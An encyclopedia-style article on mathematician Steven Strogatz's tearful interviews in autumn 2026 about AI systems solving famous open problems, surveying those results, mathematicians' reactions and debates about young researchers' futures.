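# Steven Strogatz's public grief over AI in mathematics

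## Who Steven Strogatz is, and what AI did in mathematics in 2026

Steven Strogatz (born 1959) is an American applied mathematician at Cornell University and a widely read writer on mathematics for the general public. In autumn 2026 he cried while talking about artificial intelligence on *The Daily*, a New York Times podcast. He then told the German weekly *Die Zeit* that many mathematicians feel enormous grief as AI takes over the core of their work. How far he is right depends partly on what AI had done in mathematics by then.

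According to Steven Strogatz's website, he graduated from Princeton in 1980, studied at Cambridge as a Marshall Scholar, earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at Harvard and taught at MIT from 1989 until he moved to Cornell in 1994. His field is nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems in which effects are out of proportion to their causes. He began with problems from biology, including the geometry of coiled DNA and the human sleep-wake cycle. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Steven H. Strogatz* highlights his work on synchronization and a 1998 paper with Duncan Watts on "small-world" networks, in which a few steps connect almost any two members. His books include *Sync*, *The Joy of x*, *Infinite Powers*, which Hachette Book Group's *Steven Strogatz* describes as a bestseller, and most recently *Big Math*, written with Alex Townsend. He holds a chair at Cornell for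 the public understanding of science and mathematics. He also hosts Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why*, as Hamilton (2025) notes in *Steven Strogatz Sees Hidden Unity in a World Full of Math*.

Many of the problems AI solved in 2026 are in pure mathematics, which people pursue for its own sake, and are somewhat removed from Strogatz's research. So when he talks about loss, he is often talking about his colleagues' work.

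### What a research mathematician does

Research mathematicians look for new statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects, and try to prove them. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a statement must be true. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number, so two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Checking a million examples would not prove this, because the next pair might be an exception.

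An open problem is a precise question that nobody has answered. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. It can be false despite decades of good evidence, as the first of the 2026 results showed.

Mathematicians generally choose their own problems. Terence Tao of UCLA, who holds the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, told Strogatz in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?* (2024) that as a student he had pictured "some sort of council of greybeards" assigning them, and was shocked to learn otherwise in graduate school. He said some of his colleagues choose problems for their applications, some for their beauty, and others look for the hardest problem they can find. Mathematicians also prize understanding why a result is true and how it connects to others, and they often reach that understanding through the methods they have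 to invent to solve a problem. In September 2026 a group of Fields medallists wrote in a joint letter, reported by The Standard, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

People also enter the profession by working on open problems. A doctoral student usually spends several years on one problem or a small group of them and writes a thesis on the results. Postdoctoral posts of a few years each follow, and then, for some, a permanent position. Maximilian Stegemeyer, a postdoc in pure mathematics at Freiburg, told taz in *KI löst Matheprobleme* (2026) that applicants for certain posts have needed a long publication record, a requirement he thinks AI has made absurd. He already knew of two doctoral students who were meant to solve their thesis problems without AI and then received an idea for the solution from someone who had typed the problem into ChatGPT.

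Before mathematicians accept a new proof, other specialists read it, which can take months or years, and they sometimes miss errors. In formal verification, a computer checks the proof for errors. Someone rewrites the proof in a programming language, usually Lean, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Many Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine points out in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Once they have, there is very little doubt that the result is true. Lean's check does not show whether the result is new or important, or why it is true.

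### May: the Erdős unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had refuted a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned a question he first posed in 1946: if you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid at a carefully chosen scale gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero, so the total rises only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

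The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, even this small value disproves the conjecture. The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more elaborate number systems from algebraic number theory, whose extra symmetries produce many more unit distances. How fast the maximum grows is still unknown, and the best upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

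People checked this proof by reading it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument, although the paper lists OpenAI as its only author. Outside mathematicians then also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI said this was the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield, and that the model was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics.

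Ten more results followed on 1 August, in areas from group theory to cryptography, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000.

### September: Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict weather. The open problem was whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly stays smooth forever, or whether its speed at some point can grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians call such growth a singularity, or a blowup. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, counteracts it by smoothing the motion. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup would reveal a limit of the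 equations and would not make aircraft less safe.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that the blowup can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, getting faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth even as the speed grows without limit. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force, so the proof settles the problem.

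OpenAI had begun a week earlier, on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff set up groups of AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task in many steps and can message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can blow up. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The company then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes and gave the agents working on it the Euler solution to build on. Staff also guided the agents by collecting the most useful ideas from each group and passing them to the others. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and had its proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and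 check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported.

The agents also built on an approach that few others in the field were using. Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed it in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and then with his adviser, Diego Córdoba, in Madrid. They combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, so that the whole blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could become too rough to meet the terms of the prize problem. The AI supplied the missing step, a way to keep the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two Spaniards the heroes of the story.

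Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing the same approach with the help of several AI models. They announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did, including a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first. In a statement reported by Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had finished its work only after hearing of the pair's method, and he appeared to suggest that the company had benefited from work they had done with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it was released, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

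The dispute is about credit and conduct and does not challenge the proof. Two days after the release, the European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The result came before both of Strogatz's interviews, and that month he was already discussing AI's mathematical abilities with the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026).

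### October: hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can pay for, so most of these problems took far less computing power than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat that claim as unverified until they could run the model themselves.

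Press reports differ on how many problems this amounted to. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives at least 372. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *OpenAI, yapay zekanın çözdüğü 377 matematik probleminin sonuçlarını paylaştı* (2026), gives 377 and credits the New York Times, and taz has the same figure. The smaller number is the number of "families" into which OpenAI sorted the manuscripts. A family can hold a main result together with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The larger number counts results, and is probably higher because a few families contain more than one result that someone counted separately, though neither newspaper explains the gap. On either count, the model solved fewer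 than one in ten of the problems it received, and OpenAI did not disclose which ones it failed to solve.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a reader found a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). At release, only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code. By the time of Techno-Science's report, about 42% of the main results had it, or a little over 150, and OpenAI planned to add more. The logic of those results is settled. The others still depended on specialists reading them to catch errors like the one that led to the withdrawals.

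The major results included a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium problem, and a proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya maximal conjecture, which is closely related to the problem for which Hong Wang had received a Fields Medal in July. The most startling was the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The week before, an advisory group of nine mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI followed much of the group's advice on how to publish but declined that request.

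### November: the Riemann hypothesis

Deutschlandfunk's *Wird Mathematik überflüssig?* (2026), a German radio report of 17 November, discussed both of Strogatz's interviews and treated the one in *Die Zeit* as new. All of the results above were public by then. Alpöge announced the most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November, so Strogatz was not responding to it in either interview.

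Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which takes in one complex number and gives out another. The zeros are the inputs for which the output is zero. Some are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. The positions of these other zeros govern how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis or a more general version of it.

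Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him. The method also proves the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no written proof that a person could read through.

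The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. Their joint statement, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes four checks. Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was identical to the one in Mathlib, and several separate programs then checked the exported proof. Sutherland, who had been cautious about OpenAI's claims in October, verified the code on his own computer, Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

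The hypothesis is therefore proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the $1 million. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

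## The Daily interview and how listeners responded

Strogatz's episode of *The Daily* was about AI systems solving problems that people had worked on for decades without success. Deutschlandfunk reported that he talked about machines taking over tasks that many researchers regard as the core of their scientific work. A columnist for the conservative German weekly Junge Freiheit wrote that Strogatz fought back tears in the interview. He called the technology's progress spectacular but said it came with considerable human losses.

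The columnist thought Strogatz was moved by more than worry about his own job, and that he was describing the loss of the joy of discovery and of the sense of achieving something with one's own mind. That is an outsider's reading, but it fits Strogatz's circumstances. He is in his sixties and works in an applied field, so he had less to lose personally than a doctoral student in number theory.

### Mathematicians as heroes

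Strogatz said that mathematicians like to think of themselves as heroes. He meant the person who is first to solve a problem and the person who explains the solution to the world, and he thinks AI threatens both.

The first role is in danger because only one person or group can be first to prove a theorem. Mathematicians may still learn a great deal from a later proof, but the question is no longer open. So when OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day, it took away hundreds of chances to be first, including from people who had already spent years on one of those problems.

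The threat to the second role, explaining mathematics, was more of a prediction. After an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture in May, outside mathematicians wrote the companion paper explaining the proof. More machine-made proofs could even create more work for people who are good at explaining, at least until the models explain mathematics as well as they do. Explaining is the role closest to Strogatz's own career, since he is better known to the public for his books and podcasts than for his theorems.

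People can also matter to a solution without filling either role, as Fefferman's two heroes of the Navier–Stokes story did. That may comfort some mathematicians, but the two are credited for work done before AI arrived, and a student starting now can't learn from their example how to earn the same credit.

Others had already written about heroism that summer. In August, after OpenAI's first ten results, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* compared mathematicians to John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. It also quoted a despairing post by Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote that the sun was setting on "our heroic age". In the John Henry comparison, a hero has a rare ability and stops being a hero when a machine does the job better. Strogatz's heroes give something to everyone else, either a solution or an explanation of it. On his account, mathematicians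 lose a way of being useful to others as well as their standing as the best.

Still, the phrase "like to think of themselves" is slightly mocking, and it lends some support to the suspicion that part of the grief is hurt pride. Mathematicians' pride is hard to separate from their wish to contribute, because the profession rewards contributions with fame.

Strogatz also described colleagues passing through stages of grief. The phrase comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who in 1969 described five stages in dying patients: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Later research has given little support to the idea that people go through them in a fixed order, and Strogatz's description of himself that autumn doesn't follow one either. He told the journalist Derek Thompson that he felt discombobulated on some days and exhilarated on others, and that there was also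 "enormous grief" (Thompson, 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). Exhilaration is not one of the five stages, and mourners don't usually feel it about a death, but a mathematician can be thrilled by a proof while being miserable about how it was found.

### When the episode came out

The episode probably came out by mid-October, although people usually date it to November. A press report of 17 October described Strogatz struggling with his emotions on a New York Times podcast. The Times makes several podcasts, so this could have been a different one, but the report and the later coverage more likely refer to the same interview. They describe the same guest, subject and show of emotion, and the two German accounts mention only one Times podcast.

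The German coverage also helps explain the November date. The column in *Junge Freiheit* had appeared by 7 November, and its author had only recently come across the interview. Ten days later, Deutschlandfunk mentioned the podcast while reporting what Strogatz had just told *Die Zeit*. Anyone who first heard of the episode through that report could easily have assumed both interviews were new.

### The other interviews

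Strogatz had also cried in an earlier interview. In an essay published on 15 October, Thompson quotes him as saying that he "literally cried" when he spoke to *Wired* "a few weeks ago". That would put the *Wired* conversation in about the second half of September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement and probably before the mass release of 6 October. If so, his grief began before the October results, though they may have deepened it. In the same remarks, he said that some other mathematicians were accusing the AI companies of strip-mining their subject.

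Strogatz's voice broke again when Thompson called to ask why he had cried. He was talking about Archimedes, who wrote to his fellow mathematician Eratosthenes more than two thousand years ago that others would later find theorems that he had not. Strogatz said he feels as though the letter is addressed to him, or to people like him. He was moved in that conversation by the idea of mathematicians handing problems on to people they will never meet, rather than by grief for a problem he had hoped to solve.

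He also spoke at length in *Math Vs Machine*, a 31-minute episode of *Radiolab*, WNYC's public radio programme and podcast. In the episode, released on about 9 October, he considers whether humanity's effort to understand the world might be coming to an end. According to the programme's notes, in less than four years he had seen AI go from failing at basic arithmetic to solving problems that baffle the best mathematicians.

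Strogatz had cried or come close to it at least three times in a matter of weeks, with different interviewers and once on a phone call, so his tears on *The Daily* were not a one-time lapse under the pressure of a big audience. That makes it hard to believe he was performing. But one man's repeated testimony does not show that his colleagues feel the same way.

### The letters

Students, colleagues and strangers wrote to Strogatz. Some said they had cried too. Others had sent the episode to relatives they rarely spoke to, which suggests they thought it was about more than mathematics.

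Deutschlandfunk reports that Strogatz said he received hundreds of letters about the interview. According to other accounts, thousands of listeners responded. Both figures could be right, because most people moved by a podcast never write to the guest. Strogatz's figure is more reliable because he received the letters, but it is a rough total, and he has not published a breakdown of who wrote or what they felt.

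The letters are good evidence that some people outside mathematics felt grief, or something close to it, since few people would invent tears in a private letter to a stranger. They cannot show how common the feeling is, because listeners who were unmoved had no reason to write. If a million people heard the episode, even 500 letters would represent only one listener in 2,000.

It is also unclear why the listeners cried. Hearing a man struggle to speak can make people cry whatever the subject. Some may have felt sorry for Strogatz, and others may have been thinking of their own work or of what their children will do. Letters in which listeners explain why they cried could help distinguish these reasons in a way that a count of letters can't.

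Strogatz told Thompson that people were deriding mathematicians as protectors of a guild and telling them to "suck it up" because other trades had gone through the same thing. People who think that way are less likely to write a personal letter to a man they have just heard crying, so his mail probably overrepresents listeners who agreed with him.

### Press commentary

The column in Junge Freiheit made the largest claim about the interview. It proposed AI as the fourth scientific blow to humanity's opinion of itself, arguing that humans are very probably not the end point in the development of intelligent beings. Sigmund Freud listed the first three blows in a 1917 essay. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans evolved and were not created separately. Freud credited himself with the third, the discovery that unconscious processes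 influence our thoughts and actions, so that we are not masters even in our own minds.

The comparison fits part of what Strogatz said. If mathematicians think of themselves as heroes, a machine that outdoes them hurts their pride. But Freud's three blows did not take anyone's work away. Astronomers had more to do after Copernicus, as did biologists after Darwin, and Freud's theory created a new profession. Strogatz was mourning an activity that people may no longer have much reason to do, and discoveries about humanity's place in nature do not usually have that effect.

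The columnist also worried about machines producing insights whose origins people can no longer follow. This had only partly happened in mathematics at the time. Specialists had read and understood the proof about unit distances, but OpenAI's October release contained far more than they could read quickly.

Most of the column is about other subjects, including robots, the risk of losing control of AI, and what happens to a wage-based economy if machines do most of the work. The columnist cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, and adds that this does not mean 60% of jobs will disappear. These arguments do not depend on anything Strogatz said. He had talked about the loss of meaning in work, and the columnist used the interview to introduce a warning about the loss of income.

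The story of his tears also reached Bengali-language readers in October, when Bigganchinta published *বিশ্বজুড়ে গণিতবিদেরা কেন কাঁদছেন*, whose title asks why mathematicians around the world are crying. The article presents Strogatz as evidence that the distress goes deeper than wounded pride. It explains that mathematicians could see themselves as people who give the world something new by solving hard problems, and that this identity now seems to be changing. It does not name a podcast, and its description of his excitement, disorientation and grief closely matches the quotations in Thompson's essay. Some of the attention credited to *The Daily* may therefore have come from his other interviews.

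## What he told Die Zeit about grief

Strogatz told *Die Zeit* that many mathematicians feel "ungeheure Trauer", enormous grief, at what AI is doing to their subject. He described it as close to heartbreak. The interview had appeared by 17 November, when Deutschlandfunk reported its main points on the radio. Most of the images and personal stories come from a longer English summary in the Sri Lanka Guardian, an online newspaper. Strogatz presumably spoke English, so his words have been translated into German and back, and their exact phrasing is uncertain.

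Strogatz said that he spends hours a day discussing AI and wakes early. This is easy to believe, since he had already cried on *The Daily*, and Bloggingheads.tv (2026) lists a conversation in which he and the journalist Robert Wright discuss whether human insight is becoming obsolete. But excitement could also explain the early waking, as he had told Thompson in October that some days exhilarated him.

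Strogatz had used "enormous grief" with Thompson to describe his own moods, and by November he was applying it to many mathematicians. He is in a good position to hear how they feel because so many of them talk and write to him, though the unhappy ones are probably more likely to do so. "Many" could also mean just a few hundred of the world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians.

### Years of shared work

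Strogatz said that mathematicians find meaning, joy and personal ties in struggling with a problem together, often for years. They talk, ask each other questions, go for walks and stand at the blackboard. He fears that a central part of mathematical culture will disappear if AI quickly solves more and more of the hard problems.

Open problems help bring people together because nobody can look up the answer. A professor and a new doctoral student are both stuck, either may have the next idea, and they have a reason to meet again next week. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. If AI could solve their problem that quickly, two colleagues would have to choose not to use it to keep working on the problem together.

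Strogatz's own life supports the idea that mathematics creates friendships, but it also suggests that these friendships don't depend on open problems. His 2009 book *The Calculus of Friendship* is about some thirty years of letters between him and his high-school calculus teacher, Don Joffray. They wrote mostly about calculus problems, which usually only had to be new to one of them, not to mathematics. AI has not used up such problems, because everyone starts life knowing no mathematics.

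But a career, unlike a correspondence, needs funding. Universities and funding agencies pay mathematicians to find new results, and few would pay a group to spend four years on a question that ChatGPT can answer.

Stegemeyer, the postdoc in Freiburg, regularly joins a seminar in Princeton over the internet, where mathematicians work together through the AI proofs in OpenAI's papers. He told taz that the papers do not meet mathematical standards, so the group has plenty to discuss. This is shared work too, and it may lead to new questions. But following an argument that already exists is a different experience from wondering for years whether there is one.

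Not everyone values company as much as Strogatz does. John Urschel, a mathematician at MIT, says in Abazorius's *Q&A* that he enjoys solving problems most when he works alone, without AI. He had recently used AI for two papers, and said it was similar to having a collaborator with seemingly unlimited resources. If other mathematicians find the same, AI could replace the friend at the blackboard even on problems it can't solve alone.

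AI may also make mathematicians more secretive. According to *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* in Tom's Hardware, Buckmaster said some researchers feared they had unintentionally contributed to OpenAI's results by using AI tools, which could make them less willing to discuss their work in public. That would damage the culture Strogatz described, even where problems remain unsolved.

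### Why young researchers have more to lose

Strogatz said that AI affects young researchers most, because they have traditionally developed by working on open problems and made their names by solving them. Other mathematicians agree. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some people early in their careers. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao worries young mathematicians will lose years of work.

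An established professor who loses a problem still has a salary, a reputation and other problems, but a postdoc with a year left on a contract may have no other problem to work on, and may have to apply for jobs before finding one.

The chance to make a name is easier to replace than the chance to grow. If papers no longer show who is good at mathematics, universities can judge people in other ways. Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. Tao and others also want tougher oral defences, in which doctoral students answer questions about their thesis in person. A student who had merely copied a proof from a chatbot would probably struggle to answer an hour of questions about it.

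These reforms would help universities recognise ability, but students still have to develop it. Part of learning research is learning what to do when you don't know whether a statement is true, whether your method can work, or whether to give up. Textbook exercises don't teach this well, because students know each one has a solution and they can probably reach it with the methods in the chapter.

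### From forests to bulldozers

Strogatz also noticed a change in the metaphors mathematicians use. They used to talk about mountains and forests, which a person can climb or explore, but now they talk about bulldozers, bombs and swarming insects.

Many of the reactions to the October release fit his description. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), a column on a South African news site, collects several. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. He said it was like slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, only for a trillion-dollar company to dynamite the site, hand over the bones and drive away. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel said that after 46 years he was standing among ruins. Tim Gowers of Cambridge compared mathematicians to people on a beach waiting for a tsunami.

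The change had begun before October. The Fields medallists' joint letter in September, which had 25 signatories according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". Tao's language changed too. In March, before AI had solved any of the famous problems, he compared it to the car, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Cars were fast, but they clogged streets built for people and horses. He suggested "AI planning", a discipline like urban planning that would give machines their own roads and keep mathematics "walkable". By October he was telling Bumiller, "I'm on a war footing."

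Some of the new metaphors imply that someone is to blame, since people drive bulldozers and decide to drop bombs, while nobody causes a tsunami. Mathematicians who choose bulldozers or bombs are usually complaining about the conduct of AI companies as well as the technology. The insect metaphor is a little different, and it suits the way OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes, with about 10,000 agents working at once.

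All of these images exaggerate in one respect. A bulldozer destroys the forest, but a proof leaves the mathematics intact, and anyone can still study it. People do lose the chance to work on the problem without knowing how it ends. Tao made a more accurate comparison when he said that one cannot unhear a spoiler. Some people will still enjoy the film, but they can no longer watch it without knowing the ending.

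In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026), an optimist, calls what is happening in mathematics "creative destruction", the economists' term for new ways of creating value replacing old ones. He thinks some of the profession's open letters show an instinct to return to how things were.

### A national park for open problems

Strogatz proposed reserving some open problems for learners, much as a national park protects land from development. Students could then work on a problem for years without a machine solving it first.

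The case for a reserve is strongest if working on a problem produces more than the answer. Tao argued in March that people who look for a proof slowly also gain expertise, map the surrounding mathematics, find new directions and record instructive dead ends. AI can reach the result without producing any of this. A reserve would protect these by-products, and the people who gain them would be the next generation of mathematicians.

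An obvious objection is that it would hold up progress so that people can practise. Alberto, in *Millennium Pastimes*, thinks experts would rather develop one proof fully, with all the insight that brings, than read ten finished ones, but that choosing the one would deprive the world of the other nine. People who aren't experts would have some use for all ten. Waiting may do little harm in much of pure mathematics, where nobody needs the answer soon, but it is hard to be sure in advance because pure mathematics sometimes turns out to be useful decades later.

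The reserve could be small, which would reduce that drawback, because most doctoral students need only one problem or a few. AI also leaves many problems unsolved for now, including most of those that OpenAI tried before the October release. But OpenAI has not published a list of those problems for students to choose from, and a better model may solve them next year. Problems that AI cannot solve are also likely to be too hard for a beginner. A useful reserve would need problems that a good student could solve in three or four years. Today's models can probably solve many of those, so the companies would have to leave alone the problems that they could most easily solve.

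The companies have little incentive to do so. A famous open problem is a good test of a model and excellent publicity, and Tao told Bumiller he feared that the companies were using mathematics mainly to test their models. The advisory group had already asked OpenAI to stop such tests, which is close to what Strogatz wants, and OpenAI declined. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the October release by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and that Tao shared its statement. OpenAI said it wanted to push the frontier of human knowledge. A boycott might put some pressure on OpenAI, but a company that can get hundreds of results from single prompts no longer depends much on mathematicians' help.

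Competition makes restraint harder still. OpenAI had started working on Navier–Stokes because of only a rumour that someone else had succeeded. The Daily Maverick columnist, who sympathises with the mathematicians, thinks another company's model would have produced the October results if OpenAI's had not. A company that respected the reserve would risk losing the credit to a rival.

Even an agreement among all the companies would not be enough, because their customers can use the models too, as the two doctoral students Stegemeyer knows found out. Companies could program their models to refuse any problem on a list, but a user could reword the problem or download a model without that rule. A mathematical question is harder to guard than the entrance to a park, because anyone can copy it in a few seconds.

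A voluntary version is more realistic. In a section on "AI-vegan" mathematicians, Etingof and Gerovitch say they respect people who choose not to use AI. A student and a supervisor could agree to work that way and ask their colleagues not to send them solutions. Urschel compares learning mathematics to exercise and wants students to build "mathematics muscles" even though the machine is stronger. People can exercise without banning stronger machines, and on that view students need time, good teachers and examiners who reward what they have learned. Universities can provide all three without the AI companies' cooperation. But a voluntary arrangement would not give students the excitement of possibly being the first to know something, which only a real reserve could protect.

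### Aria Beaupré and his advice to the young

Strogatz told *Die Zeit* about one of his students, Aria Beaupré, who found security in mathematics because it consisted of steps she could follow.

Her reason for valuing the subject differs from that of the heroes he had described on *The Daily*, because it does not depend on being first. AI's success with open problems therefore takes little away from a student like her. AI could even help her, because a chatbot can break a difficult step into smaller ones as many times as she asks.

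Some machine-made proofs offer much less of that security. Alpöge admitted that he had not understood much of his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to taz's *KI löst Millenniumproblem*. A reader has to trust the software for most of the proof's 17 million lines. Mathematicians may later find a shorter proof that a person can follow. Until they do, nobody can get from this proof what Beaupré got from her lessons.

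Strogatz still advises young people to study mathematics. He said he would do so even if AI soon became better at it "in every respect" and the future remained uncertain. He admitted that he has no argument that society will need their technical skill. He argued instead that schools need young people who bring their own human qualities to the subject, and he thinks those qualities could matter more than ever in the age of AI.

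This is unusually frank advice from someone whose job is to promote mathematics, but it doesn't help much with choosing a career, because many people who love mathematics don't want to teach children. Strogatz sounded more confident on *The 3b1b Podcast*, made by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. According to the episode description, he thinks the field is "anything but dead" and that this might be the best time to enter it, and for him mathematics has always been about people. The two interviews are compatible if he means that this is a good time to learn mathematics and think about it with others, but harder to reconcile if he means that it is a good time to look for a research job.

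Others do argue that society will need mathematicians' skills. Slijepcevic, a professor in Zagreb, tells young mathematicians in his letter that they are better positioned and more needed than at any time in history. He wrote it with Claude's help and runs a company, Cantab Pi, so he is speaking as someone who has already adapted. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to interpret and connect what AI discovers, correct errors in the existing literature, and explain the results to others.

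Their argument depends on people continuing to do some of these things better than AI, or on society wanting people to do them regardless. Strogatz was considering a future in which AI is better in every respect, including at interpreting proofs and repairing the literature, which would leave only the second condition. That may be why he talked about schools, where many parents will want a person to teach their children even if a machine can explain fractions more clearly.

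### Copernicus and the Norway spruce

Strogatz, like the columnist in Junge Freiheit, compared the arrival of AI to Copernicus's discovery about the Earth. The columnist meant it as a warning. The comparison can also be reassuring, since people got used to living on an ordinary planet and still enjoyed the night sky. But it took generations for most people to accept what Copernicus had found, and a doctoral student whose thesis problem disappeared in October has to decide what to do this year.

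In the interview about grief, he also said that he and his wife had wanted to know what a tree was and had identified it as a Norway spruce with ChatGPT's help. They discovered nothing new, since botanists have known the species for centuries, and they didn't have to struggle for the answer, but they still found out together.

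## What Strogatz said about AI and mathematics from 2006 to 2026

Strogatz was warning about what computers might do to mathematics twenty years before he cried about it. Until 2025 he mostly warned that machines would find answers that people could not understand. In 2026 he began to talk more about what would be left for people to do, which is closer to the loss that made him cry.

### "The End of Insight", 2006

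Strogatz called his answer to the website Edge's annual question for 2006, "What is your dangerous idea?", "The End of Insight". It was about proofs that rely on computers, and he wrote it long before AI could do research mathematics. Mathematicians could still find out whether a statement was true, he wrote, but they were "less and less able to understand why", and he feared that insight was becoming impossible. He thought this would change the nature of explanation throughout science and lead people into "an age of authoritarianism" in which the authority was science itself rather than politics or religion.

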